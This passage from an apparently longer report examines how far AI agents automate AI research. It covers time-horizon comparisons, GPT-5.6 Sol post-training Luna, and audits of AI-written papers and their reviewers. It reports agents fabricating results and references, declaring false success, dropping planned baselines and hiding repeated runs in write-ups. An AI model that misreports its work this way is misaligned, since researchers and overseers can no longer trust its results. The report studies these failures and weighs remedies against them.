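| Benchmark-based horizon of the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest comparison because they match each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. Naam concludes that the exponential charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them.

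Besides differing in realism, the two kinds of horizon measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task should take. If those estimates assume an experienced employee, the same task will look shorter, and so will the agent's horizon. Errors in human times are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler tested would only reduce a 33-fold gap to about 14-fold.

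The 80% threshold probably matters more. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, or change their minds halfway. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons, whatever the agent does. The agent must then complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would just reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Benchmark designers usually remove such tasks, so they affect the internal figures far more than benchmark scores.

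OpenAI's own figures also suggest that many short tasks fail for reasons other than length, such as a vague request or missing background. They include an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% completion rate on tasks that take two to four hours. If both figures describe similar agents, METR's formula puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, roughly 11 times the 80% horizon, which would mean that success falls quite slowly as tasks get longer.

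The type of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 1, the time horizon at 50% reliability was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check. The author thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much lower. Horizons range from minutes to months depending on the task and the required reliability, so no single number can describe what agents can do.

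Naam's argument about growth is stronger. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and a constant difference in definitions can't explain that because it wouldn't affect the growth rate. The slower growth may be partly because researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI reported such a shift in September, and it would hold down the success rate even among tasks of the same length. But four months of data can't settle the question.

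One could also object that Anthropic is far ahead, and that Naam's comparison misses this because it includes no internal data from Anthropic. Naam asks Anthropic to publish the same kind of figures, which seems right. For now, his comparison is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to forecast how long agents can work unsupervised in a company. It doesn't show that the benchmark results are wrong, or that agents save researchers little time.

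### Training Luna from a short prompt

One task at OpenAI shows how a short prompt can rely on a lot of earlier work. In July, the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after it has learnt from a large body of text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt". The researcher told Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable graphics processors, start the training script and check that everything was running properly.

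Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, explained that most of the configuration came from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's job was to adapt it to Luna and run it. This is a narrower task than designing a successor, which is what the initial account suggested. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

Sol saved up to four person-weeks of skilled work, and nobody had to break the job into steps. But it started from a recipe that people had developed and tested, and there are fairly clear signs when a running job is in trouble. Sol did far worse in InnovationEval, where it had to invent a training method. The Luna case would be better evidence of research ability if Sol had discovered that the old recipe was a poor fit for a small model and replaced it with a better one.

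### Which decisions people still make

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* appears to give agents a much larger role. It reported "early signs" that AI was speeding up its own development, as quoted by the company blog Apolo. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, had not happened yet.

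This is closer to OpenAI's account than it sounds. A project may involve a hundred choices about which setting to try next and five about what to study, whether the measure is valid and when to stop. If agents make the hundred and people make the five, people make under 5% of the decisions but can still determine whether the project was worth doing. The share of decisions made by people is therefore little evidence of who directs the research, unless the company also reports which decisions those were and what happened when agents made decisions of the same kind.

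METR's later findings support this more modest interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### How research can speed up while whole projects fail

In the shadow evaluations, agents worked on whole projects alone, and one bad early choice could ruin a project. Inside a company, a researcher can choose the question, leave the implementation to the agent and discard a bad result, so the agent's weaknesses do much less harm.

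Suppose a project takes ten weeks: two for choosing the question and judging the results, and eight for writing code and running experiments. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is 3.6 times as fast. The agents may still be unable to complete such a project alone.

An agent doesn't have to be very reliable to save time, as long as its work is quick to check. For example, a researcher might need three hours for a task that an agent completes 46% of the time. If giving instructions and checking the result take ten minutes each, trying the agent first and redoing the failures takes 117 minutes on average instead of 180. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 197 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone. This calculation ignores partial successes and the other work the researcher can do while waiting, but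 it shows why the same agent can be a great help in software and a burden on a vague question.

When tests are quick and reliable, running more experiments can also partly replace good judgement, because trying ten ideas makes it less important to guess the best one. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

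But if the work that only people can do used to take a share *s* of researchers' time, and agents don't speed it up, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*. A tenfold increase like the one Cotra estimates would require *s* to be at most a tenth. So either choosing questions and checking results took that little of researchers' time, or agents already help with those tasks too, or the tenfold figure is too high.

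The clearest evidence against the explanation would be a repeat of the shadow evaluations, using the best current models, in which agents given only a broad topic regularly produced work that experts accept. Company records could provide similar evidence. If OpenAI's researchers intervened less and less on long tasks and left the choice of experiments to agents, and good results came just as often, those results would no longer depend on people's questions and checks.

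The explanation would also fail if AI is not the main cause of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got a delayed one-time gain from reasoning, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new pace without speeding up further, even as its agents improve, and OpenAI should show no second acceleration from its heavy use of agents. A further acceleration at both companies, without faster growth in computing power or staff, would favour METR's account. Outsiders could test this within a year or so if the companies published each internal model's scores and the date staff got access to it.

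## Audits of AI-written research and its reviewers

A published paper is easier to inspect than a company's internal records, but a reader can check little from its text alone. To confirm a result, an outsider may also need the code, the data, the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) and a record of any unreported runs.

### Code without the records to repeat a run

Ding and colleagues measured how often developers of research agents release these things. They searched paper databases for work from 2023 to June 2026 and added a few older or neighbouring systems by hand for contrast. The search left 125 records after they removed duplicates. They rejected 90, many of which only matched a keyword, such as papers on autonomous driving. They read 26 of the remaining 35 works in full, and 24 of those were runnable systems.

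| What the developers disclosed | Systems (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervene, such as choosing the topic | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the results they reported | 16 | 67% |
| Seeds or traces needed to repeat a run | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking that a finding is new | 9 | 38% |

Excluding the five contrast cases, which come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry, raises the share of systems releasing seeds or traces only to 42%, so those cases don't explain the gap between code and seed releases. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so outsiders may be able to rerun fewer than 83% of the systems.

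The last row and the row on selection are less reliable than the rest. One person coded all the systems, and a second person recoded ten of them. They agreed 90% of the time on what developers had released, but only 60% on novelty checks and on selection, and 50% on how autonomous a system was. The second coder read only abstracts, which often omit such details, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information rather than vague categories.

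None of the 22 language-model-era systems in the survey had an outside check that decided the loop's next step. ChatBattery came close, but chemists made the battery material it proposed only at the end. The criterion is strict, since a laboratory test of a final candidate is still good evidence about that candidate. The finding is also slightly out of date. The aptamer search by Cutts and colleagues, published after the survey's cut-off, would probably pass because laboratory counts shaped each new round of designs.

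### Two acceptances in 2025

Peer review can provide an outside check once the loop has finished, and two AI systems passed it in 2025. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the first case in *The AI Scientist-v2*. They submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the bar for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

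That paper reported a negative result. The system had tried a change to training that was meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, but the change didn't work. The reviewers liked the clear account of the failure and asked for a better rationale, more types of network and more tasks. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found a more basic problem, an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data. The overlap made the test a poor measure of how networks handle new combinations, which the paper was meant to study.

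The second system was Zochi, built by the company Intology. *zochi publishes a paper*, a LessWrong post, reproduces Intology's announcement that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. This is harder than getting a paper into a workshop. Yamada and colleagues put acceptance rates at 60–80% for workshops and 20–30% for the main programmes of leading machine-learning conferences.

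Neither acceptance gives a success rate. The AI Scientist-v2 generated about 40 ideas. People chose three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues disclose this selection and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass review, not how often it would.

Suppose a conference would accept 5% of a system's papers. If the decisions are independent, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. A reader who sees only the accepted paper can't tell this developer from one whose first attempt succeeded.

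### The luck in peer review

Review decisions are also noisy. NeurIPS has measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with an expected 35% if decisions had been random at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

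They also accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other committee had rejected or that the authors had withdrawn after poor reviews. If AI-written papers were accepted at the same rate, a developer who resubmitted five rejected ones would have about a 55% chance of having at least one accepted. More selective prizes don't solve the problem, since the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and special mentions and agreed on only three.

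Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled each score as

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. This suggests that acceptance is a reasonable sign that a paper's text has no glaring fault, but only a weak sign that the paper is important.

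### When reviewers can open the files

An AI reviewer can read far more papers than a conference committee can, but if it sees only the text, it too can miss invented results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warned that such a reviewer couldn't tell even if every ablation in a paper was invented.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their harness, ResearchArena, to give three agents brief guidelines and 13 computer-science topics. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, making 117 in all. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code, logs and results, and two of the researchers inspected each paper alongside its files.

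| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or methods did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Departed from the agent's own plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

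Judging only the text, the automated reviewer scored Claude Code's papers close to accepted human papers, but this is not much of an achievement because the reviewer barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to 100 that ICLR rejected, a gap of 0.25. The gap in human reviewers' scores for the same papers was 1.52. If the automated scores follow a normal distribution, their spread implies that the reviewer would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

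The reviewers and their instructions changed along with access to the files, so access alone doesn't explain the lower scores in the second row. The mismatches are firmer evidence because a reported number either matches the results file or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

Codex had the cleanest record partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper and often called its work a pilot study. Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2 but spent the least time of the three, and it sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on eight much faster processors, but the extra computing power didn't help, so its weakness seems to be in how it designs experiments.

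Newer automated reviewers may be better judges. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues tested their systems on pairs of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, using signals such as citations and acceptance to determine which paper was better. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5, picked the better paper 83.0% of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with the 60% above, because the pairs of papers were different. The model's training data may also have included information about which papers became influential.

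### What people found in 140 papers

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which people inspected the files on a larger scale. FARS, a research system from the company Analemma, wrote 166 papers on AI in its first public run, for about $1,120 each, and the company released all of them. In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, with access to the code, logs and raw output.

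The papers averaged 3.23 on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the acceptance threshold. The Stanford reviewer gave nearly the same set an average of 5.00. Reviewers formally flagged an integrity problem, such as an invented baseline or a number they could not trace, in 39 of the 140 papers.

Analemma recruited the reviewers and told them not to penalise short papers and to give full credit for a well-tested negative result, which makes the low scores more convincing. Criticism of the experiments appeared in 93% of all reviews and in every review that gave a paper a 6. Reviewers of human-written papers also ask for more experiments, but these reviewers often thought the evidence failed to support even a narrow claim.

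### Invented results, from 2025 to now

Fabrication was a bigger problem a year earlier. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Its experiments tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten tasks. When the agent's code failed, it tended to make up results and carry on. The paper also found that an AI judge agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Human reviewers often disagreed in the NeurIPS experiments, so this is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it may seem.

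*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts at the research company Lossfunk to take an idea all the way to a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work, and Claude Code, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, carried it out. Three attempts failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two complex methods but ran into time limits and switched to a simpler, more familiar method. Agents also declared success when a baseline reached less than a tenth of its published performance.

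The fourth attempt produced a paper on why one way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) doesn't work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one, which also passed the organisers' code audit. But a person had to notice that some of the experiment's output was degenerate, and people toned down the draft's claims. One AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses, while the human reviewer objected to the limited scope and simple baselines.

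Outright invention seems to have become less common in Anthropic's models. However, the 80% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also includes invalid results, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 31% of Opus 4.6 papers that didn't match their files. In the two projects that the original authors graded, Kirgis and colleagues found no selective reporting by Opus 4.8. Kimi K2.5's 77% shows that the problem had not disappeared from all models by 2026. Subtler misreporting also persists. In Epoch's InnovationEval, the agents' write-ups hid or played down the repeated runs behind their scores. None of the audits of whole papers covers the leading models of late 2026.

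### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each claim to its evidence | Invented references and scores; methods missing from the code | A badly designed experiment | Extra computation while writing |
| Released traces | Fabricated results; unfavourable runs left out of the paper | Runs missing from the trace | Reviewers' time |
| Registering hypotheses before testing | Changed goals and dropped comparisons | A poor hypothesis | Less freedom to follow surprises |
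| Disclosing failed attempts | Selection from noise | Attempts that nobody recorded | Record-keeping and embarrassment |

Linking claims to evidence has been tested most directly. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a system that tags every factual statement in a draft with its source, such as a log line or bibliography entry. Software checks the tags, and a model rewrites or removes unsupported claims. They audited 15 papers from this system and 15 from each of four others, all on computer-systems problems with a fixed scoring program. Among the other systems, up to 21% of references did not exist, and as few as 42% of papers reported a score that the audit could reproduce. ScientistOne's papers had no false references among 337. The audit reproduced their scores in all 12 papers checked, and the described method matched the code in 14 of 15.

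The same team designed the system and the audit, so an independent test could well produce worse results. The links show only that a paper agrees with its records. A correctly reported test accuracy from the AI Scientist-v2 would have passed, even though its training and test data overlapped.

Traces could expose that kind of flaw, if someone reads them. Tang and colleagues show that volunteers can find serious problems this way, but they had no comparison group of reviewers without the files, so it's unclear how many problems reviewers would have found from the text alone. AI tools may make this checking faster. *FactReview* (2026) describes a tool that runs a paper's code during review. Across 36 papers, reviewers using it found an average of 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 when working alone, and spent 74.1% less time. Finding more issues doesn't necessarily make a review better.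 In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated AI reviews of papers from *Nature* journals, and one expert thought the AI did better than very good human reviewers only at checking the code.

Planting known errors is a better way to test such tools, because the researchers know which errors are there. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in ordinary papers, and *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) planted them in a structured format that stores a study's claims, code and evidence together for agents to check.

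Registration means recording the hypothesis, the test and the standard of success before seeing any results. ResearchArena gives some indirect evidence that it would help. Its agents had to write a plan first, so Zhang and colleagues could tell that 24% of the papers departed from their plans, for example by dropping a planned baseline. Registration works only if the harness keeps a dated copy that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, the agent could run the test and then register whichever hypothesis the results supported.

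Rules fixed in advance can also be too narrow. *From Prose to Properties* (October 2026) tests ARATest, which registers rules for judging a paper's claims and then reruns the code. One run showed that the paper on MMD-FUSE, a statistical method, gives a setting that its released code doesn't use. No registered rule covered this, so the verdict had to be "inconclusive". That verdict is right for a registered test, but a reader would still want to know about the discrepancy. The quality of the rules is also uncertain, because AI reviewers, not human experts, checked them.

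Disclosing failed attempts costs little money and would do the most to help readers interpret acceptances. In the FARS reviews, 16 papers averaged a score of 6. If Analemma had published only those, the system would have looked ready for a major conference. Tang and colleagues reported results for all 140 reviewed papers, so readers know that the 16 are only 11% of the total and that 14 of them had only one reviewer. Two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers averaged 6.

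Lossfunk's report is useful for the same reason, since readers learn more about the system from the three failures than from the acceptance. But neither project compared reviewers who knew the number of attempts with reviewers who didn't, so whether disclosure affects their judgement remains untested. Outsiders also have to trust that the list of attempts is complete. Analemma made omissions harder by streaming the run publicly and having the system save its files to a public archive.
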